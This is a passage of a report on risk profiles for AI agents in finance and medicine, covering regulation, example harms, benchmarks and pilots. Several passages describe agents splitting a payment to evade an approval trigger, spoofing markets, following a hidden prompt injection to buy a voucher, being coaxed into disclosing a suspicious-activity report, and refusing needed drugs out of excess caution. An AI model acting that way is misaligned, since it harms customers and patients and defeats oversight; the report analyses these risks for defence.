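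The hardest part may be making a person accountable in practice. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation assumes a human who understands the risks and can control them, while knowledge about an agent is scattered along its supply chain. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how a lender will use it, and the lender has the opposite problem. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but give its suppliers duties that match their contribution to the risk. Until the law does that, a lender can at least require vendors by contract to disclose known failures and announce model changes.

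### When the high-risk duties apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and many pages from 2026 still give that date.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain harmful practices, with more from 2 December 2026 |
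| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency for agents that deal with people or generate content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as credit assessment (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) |

The delay covers Articles 12, 14 and 26. One reason for it was a lack of technical standards. A firm that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff keep up to date. A lender that is planning its logs now has to interpret Article 12 without a harmonised standard to follow.

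Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption may not last long for agents, because vendors replace models often and a new model could count as a significant change. A lender that wants to rely on the exemption needs a dated record of every version. The delay does not affect ECOA or Article 22 of the GDPR, which already apply to credit refusals.

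## What must a profile cover in finance?

In finance, a risk profile must cover harms that an agent can cause while it stays within its permissions and gets its facts right. An agent might accurately describe a fund's past returns to a customer who should never buy the fund, or keep every share order under a size limit and still manipulate the price. The laws against such harms mostly predate AI agents. Regulators published a good deal about agents in 2026, mostly to explain how existing duties apply.

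### Five harms from one assistant

Suppose a bank gives its customers an assistant that can pay bills, take loan applications, recommend investment funds, place share orders and answer questions about blocked payments.

Payments are the most obvious danger. An instant payment can reach the recipient within seconds, and the bank may need the recipient's cooperation to get the money back. A daily limit caps the loss. A check that runs after the payment mostly helps prevent later losses to other customers.

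The assistant could also treat loan applicants unfairly before anyone makes a credit decision. It might ask people with irregular incomes for more documents, and many of them might then give up. The duty to give accurate reasons for a refusal wouldn't help these people, because the bank never refused them. To find the problem, the bank would have to compare how often applicants in different groups abandon their applications.

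Unsuitable advice is harder to detect. A customer tells the assistant that she has $30,000 and will need it next year for a new roof. The assistant recommends a share fund and correctly says that it has beaten its rivals for ten years. If the fund then falls by 25%, she will be $7,500 short. This advice would pass a test of factual accuracy. Hsu and colleagues class a recommendation as fully reversible, which is true only until the customer acts on it, so their action classes are little help either.

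Market abuse can arise from a series of harmless-looking actions. If a customer asks the assistant to sell a large holding at the best possible price, it might discover that placing buy orders and quickly cancelling them pushes the price up. This is spoofing, which is illegal. Software that checks each order separately would miss it. US futures law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel, and it's unclear whose intent would count if a language model placed the orders. The assistant could also trade on inside information if it shares a data store with the bank's corporate lenders and finds a file about a planned takeover.

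Checks against financial crime can let a money launderer's payment through or block an innocent customer's rent. US banks must also report suspicious activity to the authorities, and the law forbids them to tell the customer about the report. If the customer asks why a payment is blocked, an assistant that can read the case file could break the law by answering honestly. Instructing the assistant not to mention the report is a weak safeguard, since a persistent customer may get it to do so anyway. It would be safer to give the assistant no access to these reports.

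### The US: guidance with a gap, then a guide for examiners

From 2011, US banks managed the risks of their statistical models under guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the two other federal banking agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them through its own risk management.

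In the bank's assistant, SR 26-2 covers the conventional model that estimates whether a loan applicant will default, but not the agent that collects the applicant's details, runs the model and acts on the result. If the agent enters a monthly income of $4,000 as an annual income, a carefully validated model will still produce a badly wrong score. The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound model carries high risk if someone misapplies it, so a bank has good reason to examine how the agent uses the model.

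Some ideas in SR 26-2 would suit agents well, even though the guidance excludes them. One is "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to force a change. Another is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. For investment advice, the bank could check how many customers had to sell at a loss within a year.

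SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the agencies promised to request information about banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future".

On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners. The title uses an executive order's new name for AI in general, so the framework applies to ordinary customer assistants as well as to the most advanced systems. The OCC used AI to help prepare the text, and a person reviewed and approved it.

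The framework groups sixteen components under six pillars. Most of them correspond closely to parts of a risk profile.

| Pillar | What an examiner may consider | Where a profile could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do, who may use it and which data it can reach | Domain, permitted and prohibited actions |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Modifiers and harm scenarios |
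| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Control envelope |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who answers for it | Owner, and evidence of how reviewers behave |
| Resilience | How the bank would contain a failure and keep serving customers | Off-switch, rollback and fallback process |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Test results, audits and expiry conditions |

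The framework also illustrates how to sort uses of AI into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors a bank could consider when classifying a use, including reversibility, financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity and the scope of the agent's permissions.

The description of human oversight is also useful. In Morrison Foerster's summary, a human on the loop needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. An employee who watches the assistant's share orders on a screen may have the authority to stop them, but she can't act in time if an order goes through in a few milliseconds. The bank should then describe her as reviewing trades afterwards, and rely on automatic limits to prevent bad ones.

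The OCC's framework doesn't bind banks, and the agency doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Under the framework, examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk, because its effects appear in familiar ones such as credit and compliance. Banks would still be wise to prepare for examiners' questions. The flexible wording spares small banks from controls designed for large ones, but it could also lead two examiners to different conclusions about the same agent.

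State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September, six weeks before the OCC issued its framework, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to reverse federal agencies' practice of leaving AI agents out of their guidance.

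### When must an agent ask for approval?

The international Financial Stability Board (FSB) is more specific about approval. Its final guidance of 15 October calls on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB made this and other changes to a June draft after comments and growing interest in agents among financial firms. Lai (2026) reports in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* that the guidance contains 12 sound practices.

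An approval trigger can miss payments it was meant to catch. Suppose the bank requires approval for any payment above $5,000. The assistant has to pay a builder $9,000 and sends two payments of $4,500, neither of which needs approval, perhaps because its first attempt to pay failed and it looked for another way to finish the task. A trigger based on the total sent to one recipient in a day would catch this. The bank might add a second trigger for the first payment to any new recipient, since stolen money often goes to an account the customer has never paid before.

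Broad triggers can create more reviews than staff can handle carefully. If the assistant makes 8,000 payments a day and 5% of them need staff approval, the 400 reviews would take 20 hours a day at three minutes each. An employee assigned to do this alone will probably approve payments reflexively, so the bank's profile should record how many cases each reviewer handles as well as what triggers a review.

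The FSB also removed a recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". The comparison with employees has some value, because an agent does need its own identity, limited access and someone responsible for it. BNY's "digital employees" have the first two. But a manager who tells a human trader to get the best price can usually assume the trader knows spoofing is illegal and fears losing their job. With an agent, the bank has to write the prohibition down and test whether the agent follows it.

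In an August 2024 circular on generative AI and consumer protection, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a human in control of decisions during the early stage of customer-facing use. This trigger for human control is based on experience instead of transaction size. It is a cautious way to start, but time alone is poor evidence that an agent is ready for less supervision, because an uneventful first six months might only mean that nobody has attacked it yet.

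### The UK: what the firm must understand

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, starts from the firm's responsibility to its customers. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as regulated firms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the AI. The firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, both in real time and under stress.

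These expectations carry more weight than the OCC's framework because they rest on binding rules. Under the Consumer Duty, firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial objectives. The customer who needed a new roof told the assistant when she would need her money, so a loss from selling early was foreseeable. To show whether it met the duty, the bank would need a record of that conversation alongside the recommendation, because a log of tool calls alone could leave out when she needed the money.

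The FCA also warns that a new capability can change a product's legal status. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that an app might need no authorisation while it only presents financial information, but could need it once it starts to arrange loans or payments. Calling the company a technology provider doesn't remove the requirement. For a risk profile, this means that adding a tool may require a lawyer's review as well as new tests.

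The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from its supervisory work. The FCA first published the collection in October and has since updated it. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

The UK and US positions are compatible for most purposes. A bank operating in both countries could use one description of its assistant's permissions and controls, but it would need to give the FCA extra evidence about customers' outcomes.

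### When the customer brings the agent

A bank can inspect an agent it has chosen, but customers may also deal with the bank through other companies' agents. The bank may know nothing about such an agent's model, its harness or who else can influence it. By Hsu and colleagues' definitions, the agent would be "unprofiled" from the bank's point of view.

The simplest way for a customer to use an agent is to give it her password. The bank then sees what looks like an ordinary login. It can't tell whether the customer or the agent is giving instructions, and the agent can do everything that she can.

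The bank could instead give the agent limited access of its own:

1. The customer logs in herself and tells the bank which agent she wants to use.
2. She sets limits, such as one flight for up to $400, bought by Friday.
3. The bank issues the agent a digital key tied to those limits.
4. When the agent requests a payment, the bank's software checks the key, amount, recipient and date.

This covers much of what the FCA wants firms to work out. According to Albu, firms should consider how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Business Quarter reports that the FCA's advice to consumers describes several ways of granting authority, such as approving every transaction or setting limits in advance.

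A key can prove that the customer authorised the agent, but not that the agent is still doing what she wants. Suppose a travel website contains a hidden instruction that leads the agent to buy a worthless $390 voucher. The key is genuine and the amount is within the limit. The bank could block the purchase if she had restricted the agent to named airlines, though she would then have to approve any airline she had forgotten. Requiring her approval for every payment would also help, but would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

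Standards could spare each bank from inventing its own method. Singapore plans a "know your agent" protocol, named after the "know your customer" identity checks that banks carry out on new clients. The comparison is imperfect because an agent's developer can replace the model behind it overnight, whereas a customer's identity stays the same for years.

It is also unclear who should pay for a mistake. Under Regulation E, the US rule on consumers' electronic payments, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave access to the person who made it and hasn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. But the rule defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A bank might argue that the customer gave access to the company behind the agent. The customer could reply that she never gave anyone permission to buy the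 voucher.

Banks could avoid these questions by refusing outside agents, but a ban would be hard to enforce. Some customers would go back to sharing passwords, and the bank would lose the chance to limit what their agents can do. The FCA asks firms to consider whether accepting agents' payments is appropriate at all, but it also expects consumers to delegate more financial decisions to AI, so the pressure on banks to accept agents will probably grow.

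The bank can't inspect every outside agent, but it can write a profile for the channel they use. Like Hsu and colleagues' profile for a shared platform, it would limit what any agent can do, regardless of the agent's quality. For example, no outside agent could add a new recipient or change the customer's address. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework includes outside agents in plans for dealing with failures. If one popular agent malfunctions, the bank should be able to suspend its keys without locking customers out of their accounts. Suspending keys might also slow a sudden rush of withdrawals by many agents.

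### Attacks in a simulated bank

To set such a ceiling, a bank needs to know roughly how often attacks on financial agents succeed. *FinVault* (2026), a security benchmark, tests these agents in 31 simulated settings based on regulatory cases. In each setting, the agent has compliance rules to follow and a database it can change. Evaluators can therefore check whether an attack caused a forbidden action, which matters more to a bank than whether the agent wrote something inappropriate.

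The 963 test cases cover 107 vulnerabilities. Some contain prompt injections, some use jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety training), and others disguise an attack as normal financial business. The benchmark also includes harmless requests. Without them, an agent that refused every payment would get a perfect security score.

Average attack success ranged from 6.7% for the most resistant model to 50.0% for the most vulnerable. Even the lower rate would be worrying for an agent that moves money, because ten independent attempts at 6.7% would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures and the bank may notice them. The rates also date from early 2026, and newer models may do better. A bank can still use the same test design by giving its own agent a copy of its payment system, with invented customers,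 and checking the accounts after each attack.

A benchmark of this kind measures security, so it wouldn't show whether the assistant recommends suitable funds. To test that, the bank could invent several hundred customers with different ages, debts and plans, and ask qualified advisers to judge the assistant's recommendations. The test should include pairs of customers who differ only in when they need their money. If the assistant recommends the same fund to both, it is probably ignoring that difference.

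### The fields that finance adds

The general profile already records an agent's actions, data and controls. For the assistant, the bank would need to add fields like these, shown with invented entries.

| Field | Entry for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Regulated activities | Payments, credit and investment advice; legal review before any new tool goes live |
| Point of no return | Instant payments on release; share orders on execution |
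| Approval triggers | First payment to a new recipient; more than $5,000 to one recipient in a day |
| Suitability | Must ask when the customer needs the money; an adviser reviews any share fund recommended for less than five years |
| Fair treatment | Quarterly comparison of abandoned applications, refusals and complaints across customer groups |
| Trading conduct | No access to confidential deal files; software reviews orders and cancellations together |
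| Financial-crime secrecy | No access to suspicious-activity reports; fixed reply about blocked payments |
| Outside agents | Own key required; no new recipients; bank can suspend one agent product |
| Losses | Bank refunds its own assistant's errors; written terms for outside agents |
| Accountable executive | Named senior manager with the power to stop the service |

The bank can test most of these entries before launch. It could plant a fake suspicious-activity report and see whether the assistant can find it, or ask it to make two payments that together exceed the trigger. Fair treatment and suitability also need evidence from real customers, which takes longer to collect. Few people will complain about a fund while it is rising, so the bank should set a date to review the advice even if no one complains.

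## What must a profile cover in medicine?

In medicine, a risk profile must describe the patients as well as the agent, because a mistake that one person barely notices can kill another. It must also cover the harm that results when the agent does too little. For example, if the agent refuses doubtful prescriptions, some patients will go without a drug they need.

### One missed allergy, four agents

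A woman had a severe reaction to penicillin as a teenager. It is recorded only in a scanned letter in her file, and her allergy list is empty. She now has a chest infection, and the AI agent handling her case never opens the letter. The consequences depend on the kind of agent.

| Kind of agent | Result of the mistake | Who could still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative: books visits, fills in forms, sends bills | The intake form doesn't mention the allergy | The nurse or doctor who asks her at the visit |
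| Record-writing: drafts notes and updates the chart | The chart now reads "no known drug allergies" | A clinician who doubts the entry |
| Recommending: suggests a diagnosis or treatment | The agent suggests amoxicillin, a type of penicillin | The doctor who makes the decision |
| Ordering: starts or renews treatment | The pharmacy receives an order for amoxicillin | The pharmacist, or the woman herself |

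The risk from a record-writing agent is easy to underrate because its mistake may not hurt anyone until years later. If the agent writes "no known drug allergies" in place of an empty allergy list, staff are less likely to ask the patient about allergies. An emergency doctor might later rely on the entry when the patient is unconscious. Staff can correct the chart in seconds, but they can't easily find everyone who has already acted on it.

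Administrative agents can cause clinical harm too. If a patient phones to say that her face is swelling and the agent offers her an appointment later that week, the delay could kill her even though the agent made no booking error.

The harm also depends on the patient. If her earlier reaction was a mild rash, a tablet might cause another rash. If it was anaphylaxis, her airway could close within minutes. Her chances then depend on the time to rescue, which is how long people have to prevent lasting harm. They can save her only if:

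time to notice + time to reach her + time to treat her < time until lasting harm

The three steps on the left might take three minutes on a hospital ward, but if she is at home alone, the ambulance might take fifteen.

An agent can also be too careful. Most people with a penicillin allergy on their record can take penicillin safely, often because the original reaction wasn't allergic or the allergy has faded. If an agent ruled out penicillin whenever it found the word "allergy", many patients would get a second-choice antibiotic that may work less well. Testers should therefore count errors of too much caution as well as too little.

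### Harm from leaving something out

Omissions may be the larger problem. In *First, Do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Experts rated 4,249 possible next steps by how much they would help or harm the patient, and the researchers compared the models' recommendations with these ratings. Recommendations carried a risk of severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions, such as failing to suggest a necessary test, made up 76.6% of the errors.

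The best models were safer than the generalist doctors who took the same test, so the results don't justify keeping AI out of medicine. They also don't show how many patients would be injured, because nobody acted on the advice and a doctor might have ordered the missing medical test. The models are at least a year old.

The share of omissions affects the choice of controls. Software that checks each proposed action can block an order for amoxicillin, but it can't catch a missed blood test, because the agent never proposed an action to check. A profile therefore needs to list required actions with deadlines, like the repair orders at the water plant.

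### When is the software a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law excludes most purely administrative software and many record systems. It also excludes decision support that meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington (2026) discuss:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
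2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition is difficult for a language model to meet because its stated reasons may not be its real ones. A recommending agent could partly avoid the problem by showing the doctor the test results, the guideline and the original allergy letter, so she could judge the recommendation without trusting the agent's explanation. An ordering agent that works alone fits the conditions poorly because no professional reviews its decision.

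The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026. Its commissioner presented the change as a way to promote AI innovation, although the guidance never specifically mentions AI, as Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still cover device software for patients and caregivers, so a company can't avoid regulation by giving the same advice directly to patients instead of doctors.

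EU law starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose and has no matching exclusion for advice that a doctor can check. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, which requires an outside assessment. It belongs in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible decline. An agent that makes recommendations might therefore not be regulated as a device in the US but need an outside assessment in the EU, where the AI Act's high-risk duties would later apply too. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed lower classes for some software.

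### The FDA's unfinished position on agents

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out regulatory expectations. It contains 26 questions, and the agency has since received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*.

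The FDA's discussion paper proposes a grid for judging risk. One axis shows how strongly the software directs or takes an action, from giving general information to acting autonomously. The other shows the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The grid thus avoids the main weakness of a single autonomy level, which doesn't account for the consequences of an error.

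Innolitics also reports that the FDA would count harm from excessive caution. An agent that sends every patient to the emergency department would do badly, as would one that reassures a patient who is having a heart attack.

The FDA asks whether agents need extra testing and oversight, but it doesn't propose separate rules for them. The tests it has in mind would check whether an agent keeps its plans within safe limits, detects when a tool fails, and stops for a person before an irreversible action. They would cover the finished product as people will use it, not just the underlying model.

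Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't explain which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three US device classes.

Model updates are another open question. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make to a device and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. This works less well when another company supplies the model and decides when to replace it. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, perhaps through contracts or technical controls.

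The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product's launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, strongly supports this because monitoring can reveal failures that no earlier study would have predicted. That is a good argument for an agent that recommends skin cream, but a weaker one for an agent that starts stroke treatment, because the first failure that monitoring detects could be a death.

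In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a narrow design in which a language model handles the conversation, a fixed protocol makes the decisions and a clinician supervises. UpDoc may not yet be on sale, since no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to an article by MedTech Dive. The FDA has put AI among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

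### Utah's trial of automatic renewals

The FDA regulates products, while US states license the people who practise medicine. An agent that renews prescriptions on its own raises questions about both product regulation and licensing. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for companies that want to test AI. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic to renew prescriptions with AI. For twelve months, with one possible extension, the state won't enforce certain licensing and telehealth rules against the software or the doctor named on the renewals. Patients can still sue if the software harms them. Federal law doesn't technically let AI handle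 prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The agent may renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. Each renewal follows these steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or label.
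2. The software checks a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
3. The agent asks about her condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies, symptoms and recent tests.
4. If she meets the guidelines, the agent sends the renewal to her pharmacy and marks it as coming from AI. Otherwise, the case goes to a doctor.

She can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist.

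An unexpected allergy is less likely here than with a first prescription, because the patient has already been taking the drug. A missing blood test may matter more. The list includes spironolactone, a heart and blood pressure drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. If she mistakenly tells the agent that her last test was normal, the agent may be unable to check, because the agreement doesn't require access to her doctor's records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require this access and compares the information available in the pilot with what clinicians usually have. The comparison is fair because many doctors also renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient.

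Oversight decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. In this last phase, most cases would get no review, and a patient could finish a 30-day supply before anyone looked at her case.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months, when every renewal still needed a doctor's approval. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. At that rate, about 300 of every 10,000 recommended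 renewals would have neither doctor's support.

The agent declined to renew in the other 28% of cases and passed them to a doctor. The doctors considered 31% of these decisions too cautious, which is about 9 of every 100 requests. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more, but the tuned version would need new tests because the 91% applies to the old one.

These figures are limited evidence of safety. Doctronic's own doctors made the judgements, based on the information the agent had collected. If the agent never asked about a new drug, the doctors might not know about it. Agreement between a doctor and an agent also doesn't show what happened to the patient.

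About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The sample is too small for this to be very reassuring. If none of 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit would apply to the agent and the doctor together, not to the agent alone. Outside testers found weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, though the office considers harm to ordinary users unlikely.

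Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April called for it to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every refill. This answers the objection for the first phase but not for the later ones. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. The American College of Physicians objects that renewals are often more complex than they look, and that a request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness or a side effect.

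Ordinary renewals can also go wrong, for instance when patients run out of tablets while waiting for an appointment. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary-care doctors in at least some areas. But the state had no robust evidence of benefits when it reported on the first three months. A useful trial would compare missed doses and hospital visits between the agent's patients and similar patients who renew in the usual way.

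*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah expanded its programme in October to areas such as acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The programme's outside evaluators could remedy a weakness of the first results, in which the company's doctors judged its own agent. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

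### Evidence from clinics and simulated records

Some of the best evidence from live care concerns an assistant that only gives advice. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool that checked their work and warned them about possible mistakes, and others did not. Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

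The study found no statistically significant difference in patients' recovery, and OpenAI, whose model powered the tool, took part in the research. A clinician made every decision, so the results support using AI to check clinicians' work but don't show that it could replace them.

Researchers can test riskier actions in a simulated record system. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 300 tasks written by doctors, using the records of 100 patients. The best model completed 85% of the tasks that only required looking up information, but 54% of those that required an action, such as placing an order. Current models are much better, so these rates are out of date. It is still worth reporting the two scores separately, because the overall score of 70% hides the weaker result for actions. A simulated test can't show whether a correctly placed order would have helped a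 real patient.

Doctronic's agreement with Utah cites a third kind of study, which compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits. The main diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and the visits were not for prescription renewals. The four cases in which the treatment plans differed could be harmless differences of opinion or serious mistakes, and the percentage doesn't show which.

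### Patient data and nine agents

HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy and security of health information, applies to most healthcare providers, to insurers, and to contractors that handle patient data for them. A hospital therefore needs a suitable contract with its agent's vendor. A health app that a patient chooses for herself may fall outside the law.

In *Caging the Agents*, Maiti (2026) applies HIPAA's security rule to nine agents at a health technology company that serves hospital networks. The agents ran in production, but not inside a hospital. Maiti sorts the threats into six domains.

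| Threat domain | What could happen | Main HIPAA duty at stake | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed credentials | Another program reads an agent's keys | Access control | Critical |
| Abuse of commands | An agent runs harmful code for a stranger | Access control and authorisation | Critical |
| Outgoing connections | Patient data goes to an attacker | Secure transmission | Critical |
| Manipulated instructions | A message impersonates the agent's owner | Access control and security training | High |
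| Database access | A request returns records it shouldn't | Audit controls | Critical |
| Inconsistent settings | Staff secure one machine and forget another | Periodic evaluation | Medium |

An AI agent carried out an audit on 11 March and found four high-severity problems on three machines. One was that another agent's startup file contained 12 credentials. The auditing agent fixed all four problems the same day. It needed access to all nine machines for this work, and Maiti acknowledges that this made it the most valuable target in the fleet.

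Maiti also describes four layers of protection, which isolate each agent from the host machine, keep credentials in a separate program, restrict outgoing connections to approved addresses and label untrusted text. In the abstract, Maiti says that the company deployed this design, but the body describes a migration to it that is still under way. The audit therefore doesn't show that the full design works. Maiti also claims 90 days of results in the abstract, but the dated steps span about five weeks. The abstract includes a further claim of coverage of all eleven known attack patterns, but the body counts nine.

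Even in the finished design, none of the four layers would limit which patients' records an agent can query. Some agents may also connect to Slack and Telegram, so patient data could leave through an approved address. A hospital that copied the design should also limit which individual records an agent can query and what it may send.

Such limits can cause clinical errors if they are too strict. An agent that can open the allergy list but not scanned letters would have missed the penicillin reaction, even if every HIPAA control had worked as intended. HIPAA usually requires organisations to share no more data than necessary, but this rule doesn't apply when a provider needs the information for treatment. The hospital can therefore let the agent read the letter and restrict where the letter's contents go.

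### The fields that medicine adds

A clinic's renewal agent might need fields like these in addition to the general profile. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry for the renewal agent |
|---|---|
| Clinical function | Renews existing prescriptions; can't start, stop or change treatment |
| Patient group | Adults with stable conditions; no pregnant patients or recent hospital stays |
| Acuity (how urgently a patient needs care) | Routine requests only; emergency instructions at once for chest pain, heavy bleeding or trouble breathing |
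| Clinician responsible | Named doctor on duty, licensed in the patient's state, and a deputy |
| Time to rescue | Set for each drug, for wrong renewals and for missed ones |
| Missing information | A doctor decides if allergy history or a required test is unavailable |
| Omission and delay | Monthly count of patients who ran out of a drug while waiting |
| Device status | Intended use, date of legal review, FDA clearance if needed, approved model changes |
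| Licensing | State waiver, current review phase and expiry date |
| Patient data | Records the agent may open, approved recipients, vendor contracts |
| Evidence | Results by patient group; hospital visits compared with ordinary renewals |

The clinic should also check how the profile's entries work together. Suppose a patient who takes apixaban, a drug to prevent strokes, asks for a renewal at 6 p.m. on Friday. He will take his last tablet on Saturday morning, and most of the protection will wear off within about a day. The agent can't find a recent kidney test, so it passes the case to the responsible doctor, who returns on Monday. Every step followed the profile, but the patient has little protection from Sunday. For drugs like this, the clinic needs a doctor on call at weekends, or the agent has to ask for renewals several days before the tablets run out.

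## What must a profile cover in critical infrastructure?

An agent that helps run a power grid, pipeline or waterworks needs a profile that describes the physical process as well as the software. Its owner has to know how far the process can depart from normal conditions before something breaks, how quickly that could happen, and what the equipment does if the agent stops. Speed matters because a physical fault, such as an overheating boiler, can get worse while staff decide what to do.

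### Equipment that moves

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that monitor or run physical equipment. Suppose a power company owns a gas-fired power station and the local lines. At the station, a controller reads the steam pressure in the boiler and adjusts the fuel valve to hold the pressure near a target, called the setpoint. Anyone who changes the setpoint also changes how much gas the boiler burns.

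An agent can only do a job if it responds fast enough. When a power line short-circuits, a protective relay typically opens a circuit breaker within about a tenth of a second. A language model that takes several seconds to answer is too slow for this job, but it could keep up with steam pressure, which changes over minutes.

Controllers also often stay in service for decades, and many older industrial protocols have no passwords. A controller that uses one of these protocols can't give an agent narrower permissions than an engineer has, so the company has to restrict the agent with a gateway in front of the controller that passes only certain commands.

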